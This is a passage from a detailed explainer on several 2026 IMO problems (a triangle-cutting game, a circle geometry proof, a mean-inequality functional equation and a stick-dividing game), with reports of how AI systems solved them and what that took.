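Being safe is a slightly weaker kind of invariant than the gcd of the exponents in Problem 1, which no move by Confucius could change. Shan-Yu can keep his triangle safe whatever Mulan does, but he can also lose that safety by throwing away the wrong piece.

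For θ = 50° the multiples below 180° are 50°, 100° and 150°, so an equilateral triangle is safe. If Mulan first cuts one of its corners into 50° and 10°, the pieces have angles of 60°, 50°, 70° and 60°, 10°, 110°, and Shan-Yu keeps the second. Mulan may then cut the 110° angle into 100° and 10°, with the 100° on the side of the 60° corner. The new pieces have angles of 60°, 100°, 20° and 10°, 10°, 160°, and Shan-Yu again keeps the second.

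Mulan could instead copy her strategy for 60° and aim for a multiple of θ at D. A first cut with an angle of 100° at D divides the equilateral triangle into pieces with angles of 60°, 20°, 100° and 60°, 40°, 80°. The 80° angle at D is not a multiple of 50°, so Shan-Yu keeps the second piece and is safe. When θ was 60°, an angle of 120° at D left another 60° beside it. Both halves of the solution therefore depend on whether 180° is a multiple of θ, which is why Mulan can force 60° but not 59.9°.

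### What the AI entries needed for these problems

All three known official entries got full marks on both problems. NVIDIA has released its submitted proofs, and Moshkov and colleagues report how many tokens it took to find each one. NVIDIA's system accepted its submitted proofs of Problems 1 and 4 in the first round of search, before it had revised any drafts. Problem 1 took about 5.6 million tokens and Problem 4 about 20 million, the fewest of the six problems. Problem 2, which also earned full marks, took about 227 million.

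These totals cover all the parallel attempts and checks up to that point, so they measure the whole search rather than the length of a proof. They also don't show which method the model used, such as whether it proved that the moves end by tracking the product or by using a single counter. NVIDIA's system had no tools, so it had to find both invariants by reasoning. One of its eight standard prompts was to break the problem into lemmas (smaller statements to prove first), which suits both problems well. In Problem 1 the lemma is that a move preserves the gcd of the exponents, and in Problem 4 it is that no cut of a safe triangle makes both pieces unsafe.

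RedNote's model could use Python, which would have been more useful for Problem 1 than for Problem 4. A short program can try every order of moves on a small board, and results from a few dozen boards might suggest the rule for the exponents. In Problem 4, Mulan has infinitely many cuts to choose from at each turn, so a program can try only a sample of them.

Public models also did well on this pair. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), by the software company Cline, reports the scores of eight models on the six problems. All eight received 7 points on Problem 1. On Problem 4, seven received 7 and Qwen 3.6 35B A3B received 2. These scores are weaker evidence than the official marks because other AI models graded the proofs and Cline counted each model's best attempt at each problem.

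## Problems 2 and 5: a circle through hidden points and a two-sided inequality

Problems 2 and 5 each give a few conditions that hold at the same time, with no players or moves, and the contestant has to find a way to combine them. Problem 2 is a geometry problem, and drawing points that aren't in the statement helps to solve it. Problem 5 asks for a function, and it helps to choose values that make the two ends of an inequality equal.

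### Problem 2: the figure

Problem 2, proposed by Mykhailo Shtandenko of Ukraine, starts with a triangle ABC, the midpoint M of side AB and the midpoint N of side AC. A point K lies inside triangle BMC and a point L lies inside triangle BNC. The line BK runs between BA and BL, and the line CL runs between CA and CK. Three pairs of angles are equal:

- angle KBA = angle ACL
- angle LBK = angle LNC
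- angle LCK = angle BMK

Angle KBA is the angle at B between the lines to K and A. The point O is the centre of the circle through A, K and L, and the task is to prove that OM = ON.

For example, in the right triangle with A at (0, 0), B at (8, 0) and C at (0, 6), M is (4, 0) and N is (0, 3). The points K ≈ (6.12, 0.94), close to B, and L ≈ (0.34, 5.33), close to C, meet all the conditions. The three pairs of equal angles are then about 26.6°, 8.2° and 23.9°, and the centre O is at (2.75, 2.5), about 2.80 from both M and N. Many other pairs K and L meet the conditions in this triangle, and the proof has to cover all such pairs in every triangle.

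### Two facts about circles

Four points that lie on one circle form a cyclic quadrilateral. If points R and S are on the same side of a segment PQ, and the angles PRQ and PSQ are equal, then all four points lie on a circle. If R and S are on opposite sides of PQ, the two angles must add up to 180°.

The other test uses lengths. Take a circle with centre O and radius r, and any point P. Draw a line through P that meets the circle at Q and R. The product PQ × PR is then the same for every such line. To see why, let H be the midpoint of QR. The distances from P to Q and R are PH − HQ and PH + HQ, so their product is PH² − HQ². The line OH is perpendicular to QR, so Pythagoras's theorem gives PH² = OP² − OH² and HQ² = r² − OH². Subtracting these gives

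PQ × PR = OP² − r².

The right-hand side, called the power of P with respect to the circle, does not depend on the line. It is negative when P is inside the circle, so the product PQ × PR counts as negative when P lies between Q and R.

Conversely, if one line through P contains Q and R, a different line through P contains S and T, and PQ × PR = PS × PT with the same sign, then Q, R, S and T lie on one circle. Almost every step of the proof below uses the power of a point or its converse.

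### From three angle conditions to three circles

Evan Chen credits the following proof to Andrew Gu and Kevin Sun. Let line BK meet AC at X, and let line CL meet AB at Y. In the right triangle above, AX = 4 and AY = 3.

Since K is on BX and L is on CY, the condition KBA = ACL says that the angles XBY and XCY are equal. B and C are on the same side of the line XY, so B, C, X and Y lie on a circle. The power of A with respect to this circle gives

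AY × AB = AX × AC.

Both products are 24 in the example.

Because ∠LBK = ∠LNC, the points B, L, N and X lie on a circle, and because ∠LCK = ∠BMK, the points C, K, M and Y lie on another. The exact reason depends on the order of the points along the sides. In the example, X is farther from A than N is, so the angles at B and N that face the segment LX are equal. But Y is nearer to A than M is, so the angles at C and M that face KY add up to 180°. Chen's notes avoid these cases by using directed angles, which have a sign, so the same argument covers both orders. A contestant who uses ordinary angles should write out the cases.

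### The circle through A, K and L

The circle AKL is hard to work with because none of the conditions directly involve it. The proof shows that it also passes through two easily located points, the midpoints E of BY and F of CX.

Let C′ be the second point where the circle through C, K, M and Y meets line AC. The power of A with respect to this circle gives AC′ × AC = AY × AM. Since AM is half of AB, the right-hand side is half of AY × AB, which equals half of AX × AC. So AC′ is half of AX, and C′ is the midpoint of AX.

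Let K′ be the second point where line BX meets the same circle. This point always exists because X lies between C′ and C, and so is inside the circle. The proof then uses the power of a point twice more, this time with E and F.

- From X, the power is XK × XK′ = XC′ × XC. XC′ is half of XA, and XF is half of XC, so the product also equals XA × XF. By the converse, A, F, K and K′ lie on a circle.
- From B, the power is BK × BK′ = BM × BY. BM is half of BA, and BE is half of BY, so the product also equals BA × BE. By the converse, A, E, K and K′ lie on a circle.

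Only one circle passes through A, K and K′, so these two circles are the same, and K lies on the circle through A, E and F. The problem is symmetric in B and C, so L also lies on this circle, by the same argument with the letters swapped. The circle AKL is therefore the circle AEF.

The rest is short. Let ρ be the radius of this circle. M lies on the line AE, between A and E, so the power of M is −AM × ME. AM is half of AB, and ME is half of AY, because M and E are the midpoints of AB and YB. So

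OM² − ρ² = −(AB × AY) ÷ 4.

In the same way, ON² − ρ² = −(AC × AX) ÷ 4. The two products are equal because B, C, X and Y lie on a circle, so OM = ON. In the example, both powers are −24 ÷ 4 = −6 and ρ² is 13.8125, so OM² = ON² = 13.8125 − 6 = 7.8125.

None of these steps is difficult once E and F are defined. The hard part is thinking of these points, since the problem statement mentions neither them nor the segments BY and CX that they bisect.

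### What a coordinate proof needs

A proof with coordinates needs an equation for each of the three angle conditions, a formula for O, and enough algebra to connect the equations to the formula, but it doesn't need any new points.

Complex numbers, which represent each point of the plane as a single number, are one way to write the equations. With A at 0 and small letters for the other points, the condition KBA = ACL says that

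bc ÷ ((k − b)(l − c))

is a real number. A number is real when it equals its own conjugate (the same number with the sign of its imaginary part changed), so this is an equation in b, c, k, l and their conjugates. The other two conditions give similar but longer equations. The centre of the circle through 0, k and l also has a standard formula. The difficulty is to combine the three equations into the one that says O is equally far from b/2 and c/2.

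*Magenta* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains a complete AI proof that uses ordinary vectors. K2-Horizon-7B, a small open-weight model, wrote it as part of a system that also checks proofs in Lean. IMO markers did not grade the proof.

The proof places A at the origin and writes K = xB + yC and L = pB + qC, so four numbers describe the two unknown points. Three more numbers describe the triangle. They are r, the square of AB, t, the square of AC, and s, the dot product of the vectors B and C, which is zero when the angle at A is 90°. Two angles are equal when their tangents are, and this turns the condition KBA = ACL into

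rp(1 − x) = ty(1 − q).

For the right triangle above, x ≈ 0.765, y ≈ 0.156, p ≈ 0.042 and q ≈ 0.888, and both sides come to about 0.63.

The other two conditions become equations with a dozen or so terms. The model moves everything in each equation to one side, multiplies the three expressions by

- (x + y)(p + 2q − 1) − (p + q)(1 − x),
- 2(x + y)(1 − q), and
- −2(p + q)(1 − x),

and adds the results. The sum must be zero, since each of the three expressions is. It also factors into (1 − x)(1 − q) and a long bracket. Neither 1 − x nor 1 − q is zero, so the bracket is, which gives

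2(p + q) × AK² − 2(x + y) × AL² = (xq − yp)(r − t).

The remaining half page computes O from OA = OK = OL and shows that this equation is equivalent to OM = ON, as long as A, K and L are not on one line.

The identity is correct, and a marker can confirm it by hand by comparing the terms in r, s and t separately. The proof also checks signs, using the positions of K and L to show that the two angles in each condition turn in the same direction. Chen's notes rely on the convention of directed angles for this. But the proof does not explain how the model found the multipliers, so a reader can check every line without learning why the midpoints matter, which is obvious in the proof by circles. This does not affect the mark out of 7, because the marking scheme requires only a complete argument.

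NVIDIA's system found its officially marked proof of Problem 2 in the second round of its search, according to Moshkov and colleagues. The panel of verifiers accepted a proof only if it received full marks in all 16 judgements, and none of the 384 first-round drafts did. This standard was strict enough that the panel may have rejected some correct drafts. In the second round, the system rewrote the best drafts using the verifiers' criticisms, and one passed. The model had no tools, so it had to do any algebra of the kind above as plain text, where a single wrong sign ruins the result. RedNote and Huawei do not appear to have said which route their systems took.

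### Problem 5: three averages and the answer

Problem 5, by Alfrēds Saročinskis of Latvia, asks for every function f that takes positive real numbers to positive real numbers and satisfies

√((x² + f(y)²) ÷ 2) ≥ (f(x) + y) ÷ 2 ≥ √(x × f(y))

for all positive x and y.

The expressions are three kinds of average. For two positive numbers a and b, the quadratic mean is √((a² + b²) ÷ 2), the arithmetic mean is (a + b) ÷ 2 and the geometric mean is √(ab). For 2 and 8 these are about 5.83, 5 and 4. The quadratic mean is never smaller than the arithmetic mean, which is never smaller than the geometric mean, and all three are equal when a = b.

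In the problem, the left and right expressions are the quadratic and geometric means of x and f(y). The middle one is an arithmetic mean of a different pair, f(x) and y. For most functions it therefore has no reason to lie between the other two. But if f(x) = x + c for some constant c, then

f(x) + y = x + c + y = x + f(y),

so the middle expression is the arithmetic mean of x and f(y) after all, and both inequalities hold.

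The answer is f(x) = x + c for every constant c ≥ 0. A negative c is impossible, because f(x) would be negative or zero for small x. Chen's notes of 17 July give the answer as c > 0, which leaves out f(x) = x. That function is a solution, because with c = 0 the condition is the usual inequality between the three means of x and y. The omission looks like a slip, since the proof in the notes sets the identity function aside at one point and never returns to it. The AI proof in *Magenta* has c ≥ 0. On an exam, the omission could well lose a contestant a point, because the problem asks for all the functions.

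### How repeated application gives an arithmetic progression

The check above takes two lines. The harder task is to prove that no other function works.

The two ends of the inequality are equal when x = f(y). So let t be any positive number, and put x = f(t) and y = t. Both x and f(y) are then f(t), and so are their quadratic and geometric means. The middle expression is caught between two copies of f(t), which forces

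(f(f(t)) + t) ÷ 2 = f(t), or f(f(t)) = 2f(t) − t.

Another way to write this is f(f(t)) − f(t) = f(t) − t. Applying f a second time moves the number by the same amount as the first time. The equation holds for every positive number, including f(t), so the third application moves it by that amount again, and so on. The numbers

t, f(t), f(f(t)), f(f(f(t))), …

therefore form an arithmetic progression, a sequence with a constant step. If f(3) = 5, for instance, then f(5) = 7, f(7) = 9 and f(9) = 11. The step cannot be negative, because the progression would eventually fall below zero, and f has only positive values.

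This doesn't yet determine f, because different starting numbers could have different steps. For example, the function that adds 1 to every whole number and leaves all other numbers unchanged satisfies f(f(t)) = 2f(t) − t everywhere, but it does not solve the problem. To rule out such functions, the proof has to compare two progressions.

### Why two positive steps must be equal

Suppose the progression from x has step A and the progression from y has step B, with 0 < A < B. Let U be any term of the progression from x, so f(U) = U + A. Let V be any term after the first in the progression from y. The term before it is V − B, so f(V − B) = V.

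The right-hand inequality, applied to U and V − B, is

(U + A + V − B) ÷ 2 ≥ √(UV).

Doubling both sides and rearranging gives U + V − 2√(UV) ≥ B − A. The left-hand side is a perfect square, so

(√U − √V)² ≥ B − A.

The square roots of any terms U and V must therefore differ by at least √(B − A). This is impossible far along the progressions, because the terms U increase by the same amount A each time while their square roots get closer together. With A = 1, the square roots of 100 and 101 differ by about 0.05, and those of 10,000 and 10,001 by about 0.005. The values of √U are eventually less than √(B − A) apart, so some √V must be closer than that to one of them. Hence A cannot be smaller than B. The same argument with the letters exchanged shows that B cannot be smaller than A, so the steps are equal.

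With small numbers, the contradiction can appear immediately. Suppose f(1) = 2, so the step from 1 is 1 and f(2) = 3, and suppose f(0.5) = 2.5, a step of 2. If we put 2 and 0.5 into the right-hand inequality, the middle expression is (3 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 1.75, while the geometric mean is √(2 × 2.5), or about 2.24. The inequality fails, so no solution has these values.

### Fixed points

This argument needs both steps to be positive. If f(y) = y, the progression from y stays at y and never reaches values large enough for the square roots to be close together. A proof that omits these fixed points has a gap, even though the answer is right.

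All the positive steps are equal, so call their common value D. For every x, f(x) is either x or x + D. Suppose that f(x) = x + D and f(y) = y. There are two cases.

If x > y, the left-hand inequality gives (x + D + y) ÷ 2 ≤ √((x² + y²) ÷ 2). The right side is the quadratic mean of x and y, which is less than x, the larger of the two. So x + D + y < 2x, which gives x > y + D.

If x is less than y, the right-hand inequality with y first and x second gives (y + x) ÷ 2 ≥ √(y(x + D)). The left-hand side is less than y, so y(x + D) is less than y², and x is less than y − D.

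In both cases, x and y are more than D apart. So if f adds D to a number x, it must also add D to every positive number within a distance D of x. Repeating the argument from those numbers extends the range by another D on each side, and enough repetitions cover any positive number. So f either adds D to every number, which is the solution with c = D, or leaves every number fixed, which is the solution with c = 0.

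### A proof with calculus

Chen also outlines a shorter route, which uses the equation f(f(x)) = 2f(x) − x but no progressions. Put f(x) in place of x in the original condition. The middle expression becomes f(x) + (y − x) ÷ 2. Write a for f(x) and h for y − x, and solve both inequalities for f(y). The result is

√(a² + 2ah + h²/2) ≤ f(y) ≤ a + h + h²/(4a).

When h is small, both bounds are close to a + h. If f(x) = 5 and y is 0.1 more than x, then f(y) must be between 5.0995 and 5.1005. If y is only 0.01 more than x, the range is about a hundred times narrower, from 5.009995 to 5.010005. The bounds therefore give f(x + h) = f(x) + h, with an error of order h². This means f has derivative 1 at every point, so f(x) − x has derivative 0 everywhere and is constant.

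This proof treats fixed points like any other points, which avoids the case where contestants are most likely to lose marks. However, it needs a careful estimate of the square root in the lower bound. The notes only sketch that estimate, and a contestant would have to write it out.

### The AI proof of Problem 5

K2-Horizon-7B's proof, as Leang and colleagues print it, lies between Chen's two. It defines g(x) = f(x) − x, the amount by which f moves x, and begins with the same substitution and the same progression to show that g is never negative. It then puts x = f(u) and y = v into the left-hand inequality, which after some expansion gives

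4v × (g(u) − g(v)) ≤ (u − v)²

whenever g(u) is at least g(v). Two nearby numbers therefore have almost the same value of g.

The model divides the interval from p to q, where p < q, into n equal parts, rather than using calculus to show that g has derivative 0. On each part, g can change by at most ((q − p)/n)² ÷ 4p, so over all n parts it can change by at most (q − p)² ÷ 4pn. For p = 1 and q = 2, this bound is 1/4 with one part, 1/40 with ten and 1/4,000 with a thousand. Since n can be arbitrarily large, g(p) and g(q) must be equal.

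This proof is much easier to follow than the same model's algebra for Problem 2. Each of its seven numbered steps has a clear purpose, it needs no separate case for fixed points, and it ends by checking that the functions it found satisfy the condition. The one awkward passage is a page of expansion in the middle, which rewrites the two inequalities in a more complicated form and then uses only one. An experienced contestant would probably have gone straight to the bound on g.

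Problem 5 was also easier than Problem 2 for NVIDIA's system. Moshkov and colleagues report that the system accepted its proof in the first round, after about 36 million tokens, roughly a sixth of what Problem 2 took. Of the eight public models that Cline tried, seven got 7 points on Problem 5, but only GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 did so on Problem 2, where the other six scored between 0 and 4. The students found both problems hard, with median scores of 1 on Problem 2 and 2 on Problem 5.

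The proofs suggest that one reason for the gap between the two problems is that Problem 5 has a standard first move and Problem 2 has nothing comparable. In Problem 5, making the two ends of the inequality equal immediately gives a strong equation. In Problem 2, drawing X and Y gives three circles, but a solver still has to think of E and F or complete a long elimination without an error.

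## Problem 3: dividing a stick between two players

Problem 3, from Russia, is another two-player game, but here both players compete for length. A few small cases are enough to guess the answer. The proof requires a strategy for each player, and the most natural plan for one of them does not work.

### The rules and the answer

Liu Bang and Xiang Yu have a stick of length 1. Liu marks at most n points on it, and then Xiang marks at most n others. They cut the stick at every mark and take turns claiming pieces, with Liu going first. Each tries to maximize the total length of their own pieces. The task is to find, for each n, the largest total length Liu can guarantee however Xiang plays.

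The answer is

2ⁿ ÷ (2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1).

This is 2/3 when each player has one mark, 4/7 with two, 8/15 with three and 16/31 with four. With ten marks it is 1024/2047, or about 0.5002. Liu always gets more than half, but each extra mark roughly halves his lead. He guarantees this amount by dividing the stick in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 : … : 2ⁿ.

Liu's marks divide the stick into segments, which Xiang's marks may divide further. The players claim the resulting pieces.

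### The gap between the two totals

In the claiming stage, each player should take the longest piece left. Number the pieces x₁, x₂, x₃, … from longest to shortest. If Liu follows this strategy, 2k − 2 pieces have been taken before his kth choice, so he gets a piece at least as long as x₂ₖ₋₁. His total is therefore at least x₁ + x₃ + x₅ + …. Xiang can use the same strategy to guarantee at least x₂ + x₄ + x₆ + …. These amounts add up to the whole stick, so neither player can guarantee more.

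Evan Chen treats this step as clear and works with the gap, which is Liu's total minus Xiang's:

G = x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄ + ….

The two totals add up to 1, so Liu's is (1 + G) ÷ 2. The claimed answer corresponds to a gap of G = 1/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1). If the stick has length 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 instead of 1, the gap is 1, which makes examples easier to read.

Two equal pieces have no effect on the gap. They can be placed next to each other in the order, so that one is added and the other subtracted, and removing them moves every later piece by two places, which leaves its sign unchanged. So if all the pieces except one form equal pairs, the gap is the length of the unpaired piece, a fact that Xiang's strategy relies on.

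### One mark each

Suppose n = 1 and the stick has length 3, and Liu cuts it into 1 and 2. If Xiang makes no mark, Liu takes the 2. If Xiang cuts the longer segment into t and 2 − t, with t no more than 1, the pieces from longest to shortest are 2 − t, 1 and t. Liu takes the first and the last, which add up to 2. If Xiang cuts the shorter segment, Liu gets more than 2, because he takes the 2 and the smaller part of the 1. So Liu always gets at least 2/3 of the stick.

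Liu cannot do better with any other mark. On a stick of length 1, let a be the length of the longer segment. If a is less than 2/3, Xiang makes no mark and Liu gets a. If a is more than 2/3, Xiang halves that segment, and Liu gets one of the halves and the shorter segment, a total of a/2 + (1 − a) = 1 − a/2, which is also less than 2/3. If Liu makes no mark, Xiang cuts the stick in half and they tie.

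### Two marks each

When n = 2 and the stick has length 7, Liu cuts it into pieces of length 1, 2 and 4. The table shows some of Xiang's replies.

| Xiang's cuts | Pieces in order | Liu | Xiang | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 2, 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 into 1 + 1 | 4, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 into 3.5 + 0.5 | 3.5, 2, 1, 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 4 into 3 + 1 | 3, 2, 1, 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 into 2 + 2 | 2, 2, 2, 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
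| 4 into 2 + 2 and 2 into 1 + 1 | 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Three of these replies hold Liu to 4/7 of the stick, and the proof below shows that Xiang has nothing better.

Dividing the stick equally is a bad choice for Liu. If he cuts it into thirds, Xiang halves one of them. The pieces are then 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and each player gets 1/2. Equal segments already form pairs, so Xiang has little left to match. Liu needs segments that Xiang can't easily match, which is why he uses powers of 2.

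### How Xiang matches two sets of segments

To show that Liu can't guarantee more than the stated amount, we need a good reply for Xiang to every division. If Liu uses fewer than n marks, there are at most n segments, and Xiang can force a tie by halving each one. So suppose Liu makes n + 1 segments.

In Chen's solution, Xiang chooses two sets of segments, S and T, that have no segment in common and whose total lengths are nearly equal. Let S be the one with the larger total. Imagine the segments of S laid end to end in one row, and those of T in a second row below it, with both rows starting at the same place. Xiang then makes these cuts:

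- Wherever one row has a joint between two segments, he cuts the other row at the same place.
- Where the row of T ends, he cuts the row of S.
- He halves every segment that is in neither row, and every segment of S that lies entirely beyond the end of T.

The two rows now match piece for piece up to the end of T. The only unmatched piece is the part of a segment in S that starts where T ends, and it can't be longer than the difference between the two totals. So the gap is at most that difference.

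If Liu cuts a stick of length 30 into 13, 8, 6 and 3, Xiang can compare 8 + 6 = 14, the row of S, with 13, the row of T. The row of S has a joint at 8, so he cuts the 13 into 8 and 5. The row of T ends at 13, so he cuts the 6 into 5 and 1. He then halves the 3. The pieces are now 8, 8, 5, 5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1. The gap is 1, so Liu gets 15.5. He would have got 16 by cutting the stick into 2, 4, 8 and 16.

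Xiang also has to stay within his n marks. Suppose S has p segments and T has q. The row of S has p − 1 joints. Each of them costs Xiang one cut, either to copy the joint onto T or, if it lies beyond the end of T, to halve the segment that follows it. The joints of T and its end cost at most q more. Halving the other n + 1 − p − q segments brings the total to at most

(p − 1) + q + (n + 1 − p − q) = n.

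The count still works if T is empty. Xiang then leaves one segment of S whole and halves everything else.

Xiang can usually use one fewer mark because, as Chen points out, the cut at the end of T is unnecessary unless T is empty. If Xiang leaves the 6 whole in the example, the pieces are 8, 8, 6, 5, 1.5 and 1.5, and the gap is still 6 − 5 = 1. This is also why he could limit Liu to 2/3 without any cuts when n = 1.

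### Where the number comes from

It remains to show that two sets with close enough totals always exist. There are 2ⁿ⁺¹ ways to choose a set from n + 1 segments, and the totals range from 0 for the empty set to 1 for the set of all the segments. In order of size, the totals have 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 gaps between neighbours, and these gaps add up to 1. They can't all be larger than average, so at least one is no larger than 1/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1). This is a form of the pigeonhole principle, which in its simplest version is that if there are more pigeons than holes, two pigeons must share a hole.

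The two neighbouring totals may come from sets that share segments. Removing the shared segments from both sets makes the sets disjoint and leaves the difference between their totals unchanged. The sets can't both become empty, since they were different to begin with. Xiang uses them as S and T, whose totals differ by at most 1/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1).

The subsets of the segments 13, 8, 6 and 3 have 16 totals, ranging from 0 to 30, so at least one of the 15 gaps between consecutive totals must be 2 or less. For example, the totals 13 and 14 (8 + 6) differ by 1.

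The same argument shows that Liu has only one best division, apart from the order of the segments. Liu must make all the spaces equal to stop Xiang from getting a smaller gap. The totals are then 0, d, 2d, 3d and so on, where d is the size of each space. The shortest segment must be d and the next 2d. A third segment of length 3d would repeat the total of the first two, so the third must be 4d. Continuing this way gives the powers of 2, multiplied by d.

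### Why the powers of 2 protect Liu

The other half of the proof must show that 1 : 2 : 4 : … : 2ⁿ guarantees Liu the stated amount. On a stick of length 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1, this means Xiang can never get more than 2ⁿ − 1.

The case n = 2, with segments of length 1, 2 and 4, shows the whole idea. Xiang's first piece, x₂, has length at most 2. If it were longer, x₁ would also be longer than 2, and both pieces would have to come from the segment of length 4, which is too short to contain them both.

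There are at most five pieces, so Xiang gets at most two, x₂ and x₄, which add up to at most 3. If they added up to more than 3, x₄ would be more than 1, because x₂ is at most 2. The four longest pieces would then all be longer than 1, so they would come from the segments of length 2 and 4, which total 6. But each of Xiang's pieces is no longer than the one Liu took just before it, so Xiang would have at most half of 6, which contradicts a total of more than 3.

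For general n, Chen proves by induction that

x₂ + x₄ + … + x₂ₖ ≤ 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 2ⁿ⁻² + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ

for every k from 1 to n. Suppose this fails, and take the smallest k for which it does. The sum up to Xiang's previous piece was within its limit, so x₂ₖ must be longer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ. All of the first 2k pieces are at least as long as x₂ₖ, so they come from the k segments that are longer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Xiang has at most half the combined length of those segments, and half of 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ + … + 2ⁿ is 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹. This is exactly the limit that he was supposed to have exceeded, which is a contradiction.

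For k = n, the limit is 2ⁿ⁻¹ + … + 2 + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1. The players make at most 2n marks in total, so there are at most 2n + 1 pieces, and Xiang claims at most n of them. This is the only step that uses the number of Xiang's marks. Liu gets the rest, which is at least 2ⁿ.

### The exact value of every division

The induction is short, but it works only for powers of 2 and does little to explain why Xiang's matching strategy is the right one. Chen also proves more generally that, for any division by Liu, the gap is at least Δ whatever Xiang does, where Δ is the smallest difference between the totals of two disjoint sets of segments that are not both empty.

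The proof uses a graph, a set of points with links between them. Each of the n + 1 segments has a point, and one extra point, the dummy, stands for a segment of length 0. If there are fewer than 2n + 1 pieces, the proof adds pieces of length 0. It then pairs the pieces in order of length, x₁ with x₂, x₃ with x₄ and so on, and for each pair links the segments that the two pieces came from. The last piece has no partner, so the proof links its segment to the dummy. The value of each link is the difference in length between its two pieces, and these values add up to the gap.

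In Chen's example, n = 3 and Liu has cut a stick of length 15 into pieces of length 1, 2, 4 and 8. Xiang cuts the 8 into 4 + 4, the 4 into 2.9 + 1.1 and the 2 into 1.6 + 0.4.

| Pieces | Link between | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | segment 8 and itself | 0 |
| 2.9 and 1.6 | segments 4 and 2 | 1.3 |
| 1.1 and 1 | segments 4 and 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 alone | segment 2 and the dummy | 0.4 |

The gap is 1.8. Segment 8 is linked only to itself. The other three segments and the dummy form a tree, a connected group of points without a closed loop.

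Such a tree always exists. A connected group of v points has at least v − 1 links, and at least v if it contains a closed loop. If every group had a loop, the graph would have at least as many links as points. But it has n + 2 points and only n + 1 links, so at least one group has no loop and is a tree.

In a tree, one can colour every point red or blue so that each link joins two different colours. In the example, segment 4 and the dummy are red, and segments 2 and 1 are blue. Now subtract the total length of the blue segments from that of the red ones. Every piece of these segments is at one end of exactly one link, and the piece at the other end has the opposite sign. The result is therefore a sum of the link values, some with a plus and some with a minus:

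4 − (2 + 1) = 1.3 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 1.

Changing the minus signs to plus and adding the links outside the tree can only make the sum larger, so the difference between red and blue is at most the gap. The red and blue segments form disjoint sets, and at least one set is not empty because the dummy always has a link to a real segment. The difference between red and blue is therefore at least Δ, and so is the gap.

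Xiang can also always achieve Δ by matching the two sets that define it, so the value of a division depends only on the lengths of its segments. For the powers of 2, Δ is 1, because the largest power in the two sets exceeds the sum of all the smaller ones by 1. Chen adds that an induction on n can replace the graph, but only if it covers every division at once.

### Why the obvious plan for Xiang fails

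Finding the answer is the easier part of the problem. Suppose the stick has length 7 and Liu considers only divisions into three segments of whole-number length. There are four ways to do this. Xiang can tie against 5, 1, 1 or 3, 3, 1 or 3, 2, 2 by halving the segment whose length differs from the other two. Only 4, 2, 1 leaves Liu ahead. For a stick of length 15 and four whole-number segments, there are 27 ways, and only 8, 4, 2, 1 avoids a tie. Most people would guess the formula from these two cases.

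A contestant who has guessed it may then look for a procedure that tells Xiang where to cut. Chen describes a common type. At each step, Xiang looks at the two longest segments, a and b, and does one of two things:

- He halves a.
- He cuts a into b and a − b, which makes a partner for b.

Either way, he sets the two equal pieces aside, which leaves one fewer segment. After n steps only one segment is left, and its length is the gap. Versions of the plan differ in how Xiang chooses between halving and subtracting.

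The plan is attractive because it works in small cases. When n is 1 or 2, some sequence of choices always leads to the smallest possible gap. But consider a stick of length 31 that Liu has cut into

12.80, 6.42, 5.35, 4.34 and 2.09.

Chen gives this as a counterexample for n = 5, with 2⁵ = 32 possible outcomes. The example's numbers are right, but n should be 4, because four marks make five segments. Xiang therefore has four steps, and there are 2⁴ = 16 outcomes. If he had five marks, he could halve all five segments and tie. The target for n = 4 is a gap of at most 31 ÷ 31 = 1.

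The table gives all 16 outcomes. Each row starts from the segments left after two steps, and the last four columns show the gap for each way of taking the other two.

| First two steps | Segments left | Halve, halve | Halve, subtract | Subtract, halve | Subtract, subtract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve, halve | 5.35, 4.34, 2.09 | 2.09 | 2.25 | 1.01 | 1.08 |
| Halve, subtract | 4.34, 2.09, 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
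| Subtract, halve | 5.35, 4.34, 2.09 | 2.09 | 2.25 | 1.01 | 1.08 |
| Subtract, subtract | 4.34, 2.09, 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 1.22 |

Every gap is larger than 1, although the smallest is only just over 1. The plan therefore fails under any rule for choosing between the two options.

Xiang still has an excellent reply. The segments 4.34 and 2.09 add up to 6.43, almost the length of the 6.42 segment. He cuts the 6.42 into 4.34 and 2.08, cuts the 2.09 into 2.08 and 0.01, and halves the 12.80 and the 5.35. This takes four cuts and leaves a gap of 0.01.

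The step-by-step plan can't reach this position. Once the 12.80 segment is gone, the two longest are 6.42 and 5.35, so Xiang must either halve the 6.42 or subtract the 5.35 from it. He can't halve the 5.35 first and keep the 6.42 for later. Five segments give 121 pairs of disjoint sets to compare, and the plan reaches at most 16 of them.

The pigeonhole argument covers all the sets together and proves that a good pair exists without identifying it. This is enough because a solution only has to establish what Liu can guarantee, not give a quick way to calculate Xiang's cuts. A solver who insists on an explicit method for finding the pair can spend hours improving rules that can't work.

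Strong contestants often solved only part of this problem. The six members of the United States team, which came second, scored 7, 7, 4, 4, 4 and 1 on it, according to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Team Score Distribution*. The three who scored 4 may well have proved one of the two bounds.

### A successful AI proof

A champion contestant called RedNote's proof of Problem 3 elegant, according to 网易's headline. Without a log of the run, though, readers can't tell from the finished proof which ideas the system tried first. Leang and colleagues print a complete proof by K2-Horizon-7B, the small model that also solved Problems 2 and 5, and give some figures on how often it had to correct itself. IMO markers did not grade this proof either.

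For Liu's half, the model uses the graph argument rather than the short induction. Its version differs slightly from Chen's. It adds enough pieces of length 0 to make n + 1 full pairs, and assigns all of those pieces to the dummy. It also applies the argument only to the powers of 2, and finishes by using the fact that every whole number has only one binary expansion. Two different sets of powers of 2 therefore can't have the same total, so the difference between red and blue is a nonzero whole number and must be at least 1.

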